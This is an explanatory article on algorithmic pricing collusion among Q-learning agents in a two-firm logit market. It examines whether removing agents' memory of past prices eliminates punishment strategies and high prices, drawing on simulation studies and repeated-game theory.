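# Removing memory from learning pricing agents: does it stop punishment strategies and high prices?

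## How Q-learning agents set prices, and what one period of memory adds

Pricing algorithms are programs that set and revise a firm's prices, usually from data on sales, costs and competitors. Hotels and airlines have used them for decades, and online marketplaces have made them common. By 2015, over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a count by Chen, Mislove and Wilson cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Older programs follow rules that people write, while newer ones can learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. In simulations, two such learners, each rewarded only with its own profit, often end up charging well above the competitive price.

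Competition authorities worry about high prices set by learning programs because cartel law mostly targets agreements, and these programs neither communicate nor are instructed to collude. One common explanation of the high prices is that the programs learn to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which makes cutting unprofitable. If that is right, an easy remedy is to remove past prices from the program's input so that it cannot react to them. Whether this works depends on how the programs use past prices.

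### A market with two sellers

Most simulations of this kind use the same small market, a duopoly. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, set their prices at the same moment, collect their profits, and do it again. In the version that Calvano and colleagues used, a unit costs 1 to make and demand follows the logit formula, a standard one in empirical work on industries. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

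q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here 2 is an index of each product's quality, the 1 at the end accounts for customers who buy from neither firm, and μ = 0.25 sets how different customers consider the two products. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and everyone buys the cheaper one. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

The one-shot equilibrium is the pair of prices from which neither firm gains by changing its own price, if they play the game once. It is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it counts as supracompetitive, whatever produces it. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the two firms' joint profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a replication in the same market, put the first at about 1.473 and the second at about 1.925. Putting those prices into the formula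 gives these profits per period:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

High prices are hard to keep because, as the last line shows, a firm that cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at the monopoly price earns 0.412 instead of 0.337, at least for that period. The other firm then has a reason to cut too, and if each keeps choosing its best response to the other's latest price, they end up at 1.473.

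To say how far a pair of firms has got from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at joint monopoly. Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so the firms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, which do not include the competitive price of 1.473. If both firms charge the nearest price below it, Δ is about −0.02, and if both charge the nearest price above it, Δ is about 0.12. A Δ of 0.1 can therefore reflect pricing that is as competitive as the grid allows.

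### The learning rule

Q-learning is a general method for finding out which actions pay best without a model of the environment. The agent, here the program that sets one firm's price, starts with no knowledge of the demand formula. It keeps a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the long-run profit from each price, and after every period it revises one of them:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ profit + δ max Q(s′,·) ]

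The state s is the information the agent's choice can depend on. The action a is the price it just charged, and "profit" is what that price earned this period. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest Q-value in that state, which is the agent's current estimate of what it can earn from there on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on that future value. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far one new observation moves the old estimate.

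Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and the agent's estimate for some price stands at 6.0. It charges that price, earns 0.32, and arrives in a state where the best Q-value is 6.4. The new evidence is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.4, and the estimate moves 15 percent of the way there, from 6.0 to 6.06. (A profit of 0.32 in every period for ever, discounted at 0.95, is worth 0.32 ÷ 0.05, which is also 6.4. The estimates settle at values like these when prices stop changing.)

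An agent that always chose the price with the highest Q-value could get stuck on the first one that did reasonably well. So it also explores by picking a price at random with probability ε, which shrinks towards zero over time.

The formula above uses what Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, call asynchronous updating, which revises only the Q-value of the price the agent charged. Synchronous updating revises the Q-values of all the prices every period, using an estimate of what the untried prices would have earned. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, use "asynchronous" differently, to describe firms that change their prices at different times.

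### The state

In the baseline design, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 225 possible pairs. The agent's Q-table has a row for each pair and a column for each price it can charge, which makes 3,375 cells. To choose a price, the agent goes to the row for last period's prices and picks the price with the highest Q-value. This one-period memory lets it settle on a separate price for each pair.

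A table with 225 rows can hold a punishment strategy, a rule that answers a rival's departure from a high price with low prices. For example, the row for (1.93, 1.93) could have its highest number under 1.93, and each of the other 224 rows could have its highest number under 1.47. Two agents with this table, started at 1.93, would keep charging 1.93 forever. If one of them cut its price to 1.66 for a single period, both would charge 1.47 from the next period on, because only the row for (1.93, 1.93) tells an agent to charge 1.93. Game theorists call the general form of this rule grim trigger. At the profits in the table above, the price cut earns an extra 0.075 once and then costs 0.114 in every later period, so it is unprofitable for any discount factor above roughly 0.4. Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, and their baseline δ of 0.95 is far above it.

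Now take past prices out of the state. The agent is in the same state every period, the 225 rows become one, and the update rule loses its s:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α [ profit + δ max Q(·) ]

Without a state, the agent keeps only a vector of 15 elements, as Calvano and colleagues put it in their online appendix. Conjeaud and colleagues make the same reduction when they run a single update rule with and without a state. Such an agent is memoryless in the sense that it has no row to look up for "the rival cut its price last period". Its 15 numbers still reflect all the profits it has earned, but its current choice depends only on those numbers and, while it still explores, on chance.

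Last period's prices are often easy to get. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's interfaces let sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. But the programmer, not the market, determines whether the agent conditions on these prices, so removing them from its inputs looks like something a firm or a regulator could do.

### The baseline experiment

For their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues set α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, gave both agents one period of memory, and let exploration fade according to ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β is 0.000004. Exploration fades slowly at this rate, with agents still picking prices at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent of the time after a million. Random exploration alone updated each cell of the table about 20 times, enough to reduce the weight of its starting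 value to under 4 percent. The starting values were the discounted profits each price would earn against a rival that prices at random.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. Each session ran until both agents' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, up to a cap of a billion periods. Nearly all sessions converged.

The average profit gain was 0.849, which puts profits most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both firms charge the same price, this gain corresponds to a price of about 1.77, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In 64 percent of sessions, each agent settled on a constant price, though the two agents' prices matched in fewer than half of those sessions. The other sessions ended in price cycles, mostly of two periods. When the researchers varied α and β over a wide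 grid, the average profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent, so the result does not depend on one choice of these parameters. Profits also stayed above the competitive level with more than two firms, though the gain fell to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that two-period memory gives a profit gain of 0.574, lower than with one period. The state is then four prices instead of two, which makes 50,625 states and about 760,000 cells, and the researchers kept the amount of exploration fixed. They expect more exploration to restore part of the gain. The size of the table therefore matters separately from how an agent could use the information in it. This complicates any comparison between agents with and without memory, because removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, which also makes learning far quicker.

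The experiment is a poor guide to how soon such prices would appear in a real market. Convergence took more than 1.5 million periods on average, and if prices change hourly, even a million periods is more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains why it takes so long. Visiting 3,375 cells 20 times each would need only 67,500 periods of pure exploration, but an agent gains nothing by coordinating with a rival that prices at random, so the agents also need a long stretch in which both mostly charge what they have learned to charge. Frick reduces the time to about 50,000 periods, or six years at the hourly rate, with a newer algorithm that updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together. This suggests that the slowness is partly due to the table-based method, though six years is still a long time. In 36 percent of his simulations, the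 learned responses made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not show whether two agents have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable or have good reason not to undercut. Calvano and colleagues care about the difference because economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments that make each firm better off keeping its price up.

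Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme by waiting until a pair had converged, then forcing one agent to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its profit in that period. Both agents then carried on with the policies they had learned. The paper's appendix reports that, on average, the other agent cut its own price by 12.7 percent in the next period, and the whole episode lasted 5.7 periods, with both prices climbing back gradually after that cut. From an arbitrary one of the 225 states, the median time to return to the long-run prices was five periods.

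When one agent in a pair that had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, was forced to cut its price, the rival dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. The agent that had made the cut moved to a similar price in the next period, rising to about 1.56 after a cut to 1.43 and falling to about 1.55 after a cut to 1.74. The cut reduced its discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average. Across all sessions, the cut that was best for immediate profit was unprofitable overall in 93.6 percent of cases.

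Calvano and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. In their view, the agents have learned on their own to respond to a price cut with a short price war and then resume cooperation, and the prospect of that war keeps prices up. Grim trigger never appeared in their sessions. They think this is because the agents explore at random so often that one would soon set off the trigger by accident, leaving both stuck at low prices until further exploration got them out, whereas strategies that return to cooperation after a punishment can survive that much exploration.

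They rely heavily on the small price cuts as evidence. A pair of prices that merely drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance should move towards that point, but after a cut from 1.78 to 1.74 both prices first fell much further away, which fits punishment better than passive drift. They also cite two other results. Across the grid of learning parameters, the harshness of the rival's response had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain. And when they lowered the discount factor δ, so that future losses counted for less, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, as the theory of punishment would predict. Below that value the profit gain gradually rose again, contrary to the theory, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the effective speed of learning.

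Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern when they trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market and forced the same kind of cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the pairs, and the mean return time was 4.7 periods, although they dispute that this should be called punishment. Their main measure of how high prices went, 0.668, is not directly comparable with 0.849 because they calculate it from prices instead of profits. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so if both agents charge 1.77, they score about 0.85 on the profit scale but only about 0.65 on the price scale. The two experiments therefore roughly agree.

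These results came from agents with a table of 225 rows. Calvano and colleagues interpret one row as holding the high price and the others as holding the response to any agent that departs from it. An agent with a single row cannot store that response, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the stateless design as unable to represent trigger strategies. Consistent with this, Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains in their own memoryless runs. But the single row still changes every period in response to profits, which depend on what the other agent charges while it is also learning. This leaves the question of how much of the rise in prices remains when the table has only one row.

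## The argument that no memory means no collusion

If punishment is what keeps prices up, removing the agents' memory should eliminate the entire rise. Calvano and colleagues write that collusion is not feasible without memory because the algorithms "cannot punish deviations". The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. At a supracompetitive price, each firm can earn more this period by undercutting the other.
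2. Only the expectation of a later loss can deter it from doing so.
3. The other firm can impose that loss only if its later prices depend on what happened before.
4. A memoryless agent's price does not depend on what happened before.
5. So nothing deters undercutting between memoryless agents, and the only prices they can settle on are one-shot equilibria.

If the argument holds, it would make a regulator's job easier. They could just check what information a pricing program receives, without having to work out what strategy it has learned.

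### An example with two prices

Suppose each firm can charge only a high price or a low one, with these profits per period (firm 1's profit comes first):

| | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Firm 1 low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other firm does, so the only equilibrium when the game is played once is for both to charge it. Yet each would earn twice as much if both charged the high price.

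Now give each firm one period of memory and the grim trigger rule, which here means charging the high price only if both firms did so last period. A firm that keeps to the rule earns 2 in every period, worth 2/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting does not pay if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 40, while undercutting is worth 22. The threat is also credible. Once either firm has charged the low price, the other will charge it from then on, so a firm that went back to the high price would earn 0 instead of 1.

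A gentler rule, win-stay, lose-shift, fails in this game. Under this rule, each firm charges high if both charged the same price last period and low otherwise. After an undercut, both firms charge low for one period and then return to the high price. The undercutter gains 1 now and loses 1 a period later, so it profits from undercutting at any δ below 1. Two periods of low prices would deter undercutting for δ above about 0.62. Firms with two periods of memory can punish for exactly that long, but firms that remember only the last period cannot, because they see low–low after both the first and the second period of punishment.

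Without memory there is no threat at all. If firm 2 charges the high price every period regardless, firm 1 earns 2 by matching it and 3 by undercutting, now and in every later period. The Q-values of a memoryless firm 1 that has fully learned to play against this rival are

Q(low) = 3 + δV and Q(high) = 2 + δV,

where V is the larger of the two. The term δV is the same in both lines because firm 1's price today has no effect on what it can earn tomorrow. At δ = 0.95 the values are 60 and 59, and the gap is 1 at every other δ too. Patience, on which the trigger strategy depended entirely, drops out of the comparison.

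In this game, collusion fails if even one firm lacks memory. If firm 2 cannot react, firm 1 will undercut it no matter how long firm 1's own memory is, and firm 2 then does better by charging the low price too.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove a more general version for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. They call charging the high price whatever happened last period "naive collusion", and show that it is an equilibrium only if the high price is already a one-shot equilibrium price. Grim trigger, by contrast, is an equilibrium once the firms are patient enough. The firms in their model have one period of memory, so a naively colluding firm has a full table in which every row recommends the same price. Having memory is therefore not enough to sustain a high price, because the firm's policy also has to use it.

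### How much one period can support

Going from no memory to one period can greatly enlarge the set of equilibria. Under the folk theorem, almost any division of profits can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold it down to. The usual proofs let players condition their actions on the full history of play. But Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved in *Repeated games with one-memory* that the theorem still holds with one period of memory if the players have a rich enough set of actions. Robert Aumann had suggested in 1981 that a short memory might rule out most of these equilibria.

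Their proof works because players can encode the history in their current actions. If prices can take any value, two firms can charge 1.500 in the first period of a price war and 1.501 in the second, and each can then tell from last period's prices how far the war has progressed. Calvano and colleagues cite this result to support giving their agents only one period of memory. It also helps explain how those agents' prices could climb back over several periods after a forced price cut. As long as each step up is a different price, an agent needs only the latest pair of prices to choose the next step.

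With two players, Barlo and colleagues also require a common punishment, meaning one course of play that punishes either player. Permanent low prices are such a punishment in the two-price example. In an earlier working paper, *One-Memory in Repeated Games* (2007), Barlo and Carmona needed this condition only for some stronger results, not for the folk theorem itself.

One period of memory can be too little when players have few actions to choose from. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (2011), by the same three economists, notes that in some games with finitely many actions, one-period memory cannot support any efficient outcome, however patient the players are. This is because players may be unable to tell from such a short record whether anyone has deviated, or who did.

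A version of one of their examples fits the two-price game. Suppose the firms take turns undercutting, so that each earns 3 and 0 alternately, an average of 1.5, and respond to any break in this pattern with low prices forever. During the punishment, each firm remembers only that both prices were low last period. If δ is above 0.5, either firm gains by charging the high price once. It gives up 1 in that period, but the firms can't tell high–low from an ordinary turn in the cycle, so both go back to taking turns. Because neither firm would carry out the punishment, the threat of it cannot sustain the pattern.

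This simple strategy still fails if the memory is lengthened to any fixed number of periods, because a firm can act so that the remembered record looks normal again. Barlo and colleagues solve the problem with more elaborate strategies, in which players regularly perform particular sequences of actions, which the paper compares to rituals. A player with limited memory will still remember one of these sequences and can tell from it whether a punishment is under way and against whom. With these strategies, players with a long enough finite memory can come as close as desired to any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

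*Repeated Games with M-Period Bounded Memory (Pure Strategies)* (Sabourian, 1998) finds that when players do not discount the future, the set of equilibria grows roughly exponentially with the length of memory but only polynomially with the number of action combinations. The number of histories that an agent can tell apart grows in the same way.

All these results assume that firms see each other's prices. Barlo and colleagues describe an example by Cole and Kocherlakota in which the players of a prisoner's dilemma see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. The example considers only symmetric equilibria. For some parameter values, the only such equilibrium with finite memory is to defect in every period, however long the memory is, while unlimited memory allows others. So in a market where rivals' prices are hard to observe, finite memory may support no more collusion than no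 memory.

Where prices are visible, though, shortening an agent's memory looks like a poor substitute for removing it. Cutting the record from a month to a single period could leave most of the collusive equilibria in place, and only removing that last period would eliminate them. But learning agents may not find the equilibria that exist. Calvano and colleagues' agents did worse with two periods of memory than with one.

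### When firms take turns

So far both firms have set their prices at the same time. The argument runs into difficulty if they move alternately, as in Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988). Each firm's price stays fixed for two periods, and the other firm resets its price halfway through. The products are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices split it. Maskin and Tirole consider only strategies in which a firm's price depends only on the other firm's current price. By the usual standard these firms have no memory, since they keep no record of earlier periods and respond only to a price that affects their current profit.

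These firms can still sustain the monopoly price. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, production is free, demand is 1 − p, and the firms choose among seven prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. The monopoly price is 1/2. On a scale where it yields a total profit of 9, a price of 1/3 yields 8 and a price of 1/6 yields 5. Each firm follows these rules:

- If the other firm's price is 1/2 or more, charge 1/2.
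- If it is 1/3, charge 1/6.
- If it is 1/6, either charge 1/6 as well or go back to 1/2, choosing at random with suitable odds.
- If it is 0, charge 1/2.

Suppose both firms are at 1/2 and firm 1 considers a cut to 1/3. Its profits are as follows if it is also the one that ends the price war:

| Period | Firm 1 stays at 1/2 | Firm 1 cuts to 1/3 | What happens after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
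| 1 | 4.5 | 8 | Firm 1 takes the whole market |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0 | Firm 2 goes down to 1/6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | Firm 1 goes back to 1/2 |
| 4 onwards | 4.5 | 4.5 | Firm 2 joins it at 1/2 |

Over the first three periods, firm 1 earns 8 if it cuts its price, instead of 13.5. With δ = 0.95, its total discounted profit is about 85 if it cuts and 90 if it does not. (In period 3 it could also stay at 1/6, which is worth exactly as much.) Firm 2 does not need to remember the earlier high price to respond this way. It goes down to 1/6 because that is its most profitable response to a rival now charging 1/3, and this response is enough to leave firm 1 worse off for having cut.

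Maskin and Tirole show that this result is not limited to one example. If firms are patient and the price steps are small, any price at which the market settles gives the firms at least four-sevenths of the monopoly profit. The other equilibria are Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. In the symmetric cycles, average joint profit is at least half the monopoly level. None of the equilibria comes close to the competitive level of profit, although the argument predicts that level for firms that do not condition on the past.

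The argument fails here because firm 1's price cut from last period is still in force when firm 2 chooses, so firm 2 can react to it without remembering anything. Hiding the cut would remove the reaction, but firm 2 would then not know what price it was competing against. A price of 1/3 earns 8 against a rival at 1/2 and nothing against a rival at 1/6, and an agent that cannot see the standing price cannot tell which it faces. With simultaneous moves, last period's prices have no such effect on today's profit, so an agent that cannot see them loses, at most, some help in predicting what its rival is about to charge.

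Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, put two Q-learning agents into this market. The state was the rival's current price and nothing else, so with seven prices the table had only 49 cells. Because a price lasts for two periods, each new estimate adds up two profits before it looks further ahead:

profit now + δ × profit next period + δ² × the best Q-value in the state after that.

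Klein counted a run as collusive only if profits were above a competitive benchmark and each agent's policy was a best response to the other's. The benchmark was the most competitive of Maskin and Tirole's cycles, which with seven prices gives each firm about 0.061 per period, roughly half the joint-monopoly profit of 0.125. When the list of prices was short, the agents often reached collusive equilibria, and Klein forced a price cut to confirm that they had learned to punish. With longer lists, they increasingly ended up in Edgeworth cycles, which were generally not equilibria but still kept average prices above the competitive level.

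How much this matters depends on how firms reprice. Klein thinks it very unlikely that competing algorithms update at exactly the same time, or that they act without knowing their rivals' current prices. If he is right, a rule that removed agents' memory of past prices but let them see current ones would not stop this form of punishment.

### Best responses and traces of the past

Even with simultaneous moves, the conclusion follows only if the agents learn to play best responses to each other. An agent may never discover that undercutting is profitable. A single Q-learning agent in an unchanging environment will eventually find its best policy under fairly mild conditions. But two agents that learn at the same time keep changing each other's environment, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that nothing then guarantees best responses. In their baseline experiment with memory, both agents'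 policies were exact best responses along the path of play in 50.5 percent of sessions, although the average loss from falling short was only about 0.2 percent. The failure can be more serious, as Chica and colleagues prove that firms can lock in a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable.

If collusion means a scheme of rewards and punishments, then removing the agents' ability to react rules it out almost by definition when they move simultaneously. The claim that prices will also fall to the competitive level is separate, and it assumes that agents best-respond to each other. The same assumption matters when Calvano and colleagues infer from the near-competitive prices of their memoryless agents that agents with memory must charge more because they have learned more sophisticated strategies. If memoryless agents can also settle on high prices because they fail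 to find the profitable undercut, high prices alone are weaker evidence of such strategies.

The argument also assumes that a policy with no history in its state carries no trace of the past. But Q-values are built from past profits. Take a memoryless agent in the two-price game with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, whose Q-values are 40 for the high price and 39.5 for the low one. It charges the high price. If its rival undercuts, it earns 0, and the Q-value of the high price falls to

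0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.95 × 40) = 39.7.

The high price still has the higher value, so the agent charges it again. If the rival undercuts a second time, the same calculation gives about 39.4, and the agent switches to the low price. It has responded to two price cuts by cutting its own price, even though its state contains no past prices.

Premise 4 is therefore true of an agent whose Q-values are frozen, since it will always charge the same price, but not of one that is still learning, even if no other input, such as recent sales, gives it information about the past. The learning agent's reaction is much cruder than a trigger strategy, because a collapse in demand that also cut its profit to 0 would have lowered the Q-value by exactly as much as the rival's undercutting did.

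## Whether punishment is what holds prices up when agents have memory

An agent with no record of past prices cannot respond to a rival's price cut. Removing memory therefore lowers prices only if the threat of that response was keeping them high. The main evidence that it was comes from Calvano and colleagues, who forced one agent to cut its price. The rival responded with low prices of its own, and the agent that cut first nearly always lost money overall. Other researchers accept that agents behave this way but dispute that the behaviour deters price cuts.

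### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if agents keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if the agents are missing an opportunity to earn more. Only genuine collusion needs memory, because an agent can fail to learn that undercutting is profitable even with no past prices in its state.

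The experiments varied the discount factor δ to separate punishment from other causes of high prices. An agent with δ near 0 gives almost no weight to future profit, so no threat can influence it. If its prices are still high, something other than punishment must be responsible. The agents had one period of memory and sold identical products that cost 1 to make, to buyers willing to pay up to 2. When the agents explored at random, as in the baseline experiment, they priced competitively at low δ, and their prices rose with δ until they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

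Agents that explored through optimistic initialization, however, charged high prices even when they were impatient, with δ close to 0. In this method, every Q-value starts higher than anything the agent can earn, so trying a price lowers its estimated value and the agent moves on to another. Forced price cuts showed that punishment sustained the high prices of the randomly exploring agents but not those of the optimistic, impatient ones. Calvano and colleagues conclude that patient agents with memory and enough random exploration genuinely collude.

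*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) gives some support to the idea that punishment holds prices up, in a market simple enough to interpret the learned strategies. Its Q-learning agents learn to punish price deviations, and the most successful ones learn win-stay, lose-shift, which is a forgiving rule.

The discount-factor test is weaker than it looks, though, because changing δ also affects what the agents manage to learn.

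### A price war that deters only one firm

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cut the baseline market down to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. With one period of memory, each firm then has only 16 possible strategies, so a computer can check all 256 pairs of strategies for equilibrium. (With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.) They give an example of two strategies that produce the price pattern from the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium:

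| Last period's prices | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | High | High |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Low | Low |
| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If firm 1 cuts its price for one period, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 a period later, so the cut is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.27. Firm 2, however, would earn 9 percent more in every period if it charged the low price forever, because firm 1 would keep charging the high one. Firm 2 keeps its price high only because it has not discovered this. A researcher who saw only the response to firm 1's cut would report a punishment.

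In this example, forcing the price cut on firm 2 would have revealed the problem, because firm 1 does not react to it. The example shows that an unprofitable price cut is not enough to establish an equilibrium, but it does not show that the test fails when researchers apply it to both firms. Even when they test both, a longer or more complicated deviation may be profitable.

Den Boer and colleagues found that agents reached a punishment equilibrium in about 43 percent of 1,000 two-price runs. Both agents ended with win-stay, lose-shift in 41 percent of runs and with grim trigger in 2.4 percent. In another 3.6 percent, both always charged the low price. The remaining runs, about 53 percent, ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing occurred without a punishment equilibrium.

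The timing in these runs is better evidence for punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium only once agents pick random prices less than about 29 percent of the time, because a rival that often prices at random can't be relied on to punish or cooperate. The rate of random pricing fell to that level in period 12,308. Almost no pairs played the strategy before then, and it began to spread soon after. This suggests that the agents were responding to what a price cut would cost them, at least in the pairs that learned the strategy.

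The share of pairs with punishing strategies fell to zero as δ approached 1, even though punishment should work best there. The researchers suspect that the Q-values have too far to rise before exploration fades. They add that agents in this case may still often charge high prices without a punishment strategy. A high profit gain therefore doesn't show that agents punish, since two firms that always charged the monopoly price would also have a profit gain of 1.

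The 2026 journal version, *Artificial Collusion*, accepts that Q-learning agents can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. In the working paper's calculation, at δ = 0.95 everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to its discounted profit, and the baseline agents need more than a million periods to converge. This argument concerns whether a firm would want such an agent and does not settle what holds prices up after the agents have converged.

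### Price rises set off the same price war

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars followed price rises as well as price cuts. If low prices were a punishment for undercutting, a firm that raised its price would be expected to escape them. Some of the agents also settled on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and penalised departures from those outcomes.

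Answering a price rise with low prices does not refute the punishment explanation, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. A firm following grim trigger also responds to any departure from the high price, including a rise, with low prices. Calvano and colleagues make this point in reply, but they find it puzzling that agents learning purely by trial and error would come to punish higher prices.

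Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 pairs. They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. That is at least as low as the price of about 1.54 that Calvano and colleagues saw in response to price cuts from 1.78.

The agents may respond this way because of what they learned early in training. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that while a rival prices at random, the most profitable price is about 1.58 in every state. The agents' starting Q-values favour the same price. By the profit formula, the best reply to 1.58 is about 1.52. Rows of the Q-table that the agents rarely visit later may still reflect this period. So when a pair moves away from its usual prices, whether up or down, it may land in rows where low prices have the highest Q-values because of what the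 agents learned before they began to cooperate. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the size of the response and doesn't assume that the low prices are meant to deter anyone.

It would also weaken Calvano and colleagues' argument against passive drift, which rests on their finding that after a small price cut, both prices first fell further. Two agents with lookup tables need not drift back smoothly, because a change of one price step moves both to a different row, and the prices in adjacent rows can be far apart.

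### What the agents' tables contain

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined the agents' tables directly. After two million periods of training, they switched off learning and exploration, so each agent only looked up last period's prices and charged the price its table indicated.

They first confirmed the original result pair by pair, which answers den Boer and colleagues' objection that averages could hide many pairs that behaved differently. After a forced price cut, prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 98.2 percent of pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in the period of the cut and an average discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards.

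When both agents' tables are fixed, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle on a constant pair or a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced every path and found that, for 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all starting prices led to the same constant pair or cycle. Such agents will return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not anyone has cheated. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned after 70.4 percent of forced price cuts, taking about 14 periods, compared with 99.2 percent and about 5 periods for trained pairs in the same kind of trial.

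The return to the high price is therefore poor evidence of punishment, but a single attractor is not evidence against it. Two firms playing win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every starting point, and in some markets this is a punishment equilibrium because the profit a firm would lose before the high price returns deters it from cutting its price.

The researchers then matched each agent with an opponent programmed to play grim trigger, starting from a cooperative price. The opponent would keep its price up for as long as the agent did. Within four periods, 77 percent of the 2,048 agents undercut it and then stayed in the permanent price war that followed.

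This makes it unlikely that most agents had learned a general rule against provoking a punisher, but it does not show that they ignored the reactions of the partners they trained with. A frozen agent cannot find out what kind of opponent it faces, and the test's cooperative starting price may correspond to a row that the agent seldom reached with its own partner.

They also compared each agent's reaction to its rival's price with the best response in a one-shot game. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This is weak evidence about punishment, since a trigger strategy would not follow the one-shot best response either. In a more useful check, they wrote punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size. The rules worked as intended, so the tables were large enough to hold a clear punishment strategy, even though the agents had not learned one.

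An agent could depart from its usual prices in other ways than a one-period cut. If its partner's table is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, and dynamic programming can find the most profitable plan exactly. The plan accounts for the partner's reactions and can last any number of periods. Switching to this plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and in only one pair were both agents doing so.

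This is the strongest evidence against the claim that punishment holds these prices up, because the partner's reactions would then have to make every departure unprofitable. However, Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents played best responses along the usual path in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only whether an agent could gain by changing one price on that path and then following its table again. An agent can pass that check and still miss a profitable longer plan, because the plan may pass through states where its table is poor.

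Differences in training explain some of the gap. The main population trained for a fixed number of periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. Five further pairs trained without restarts until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. For these pairs, the best deviation still gained 10.4 percent, which is a large missed opportunity, but five pairs are too few to say how typical it is.

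**New partners.** Finally, they matched agents from different training runs with each other. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 across 2,000 new matches. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier found a similar drop with 20 prices. In the new matches, the index fell about as far, to 0.138, between agents whose old pairs had settled on the same price.

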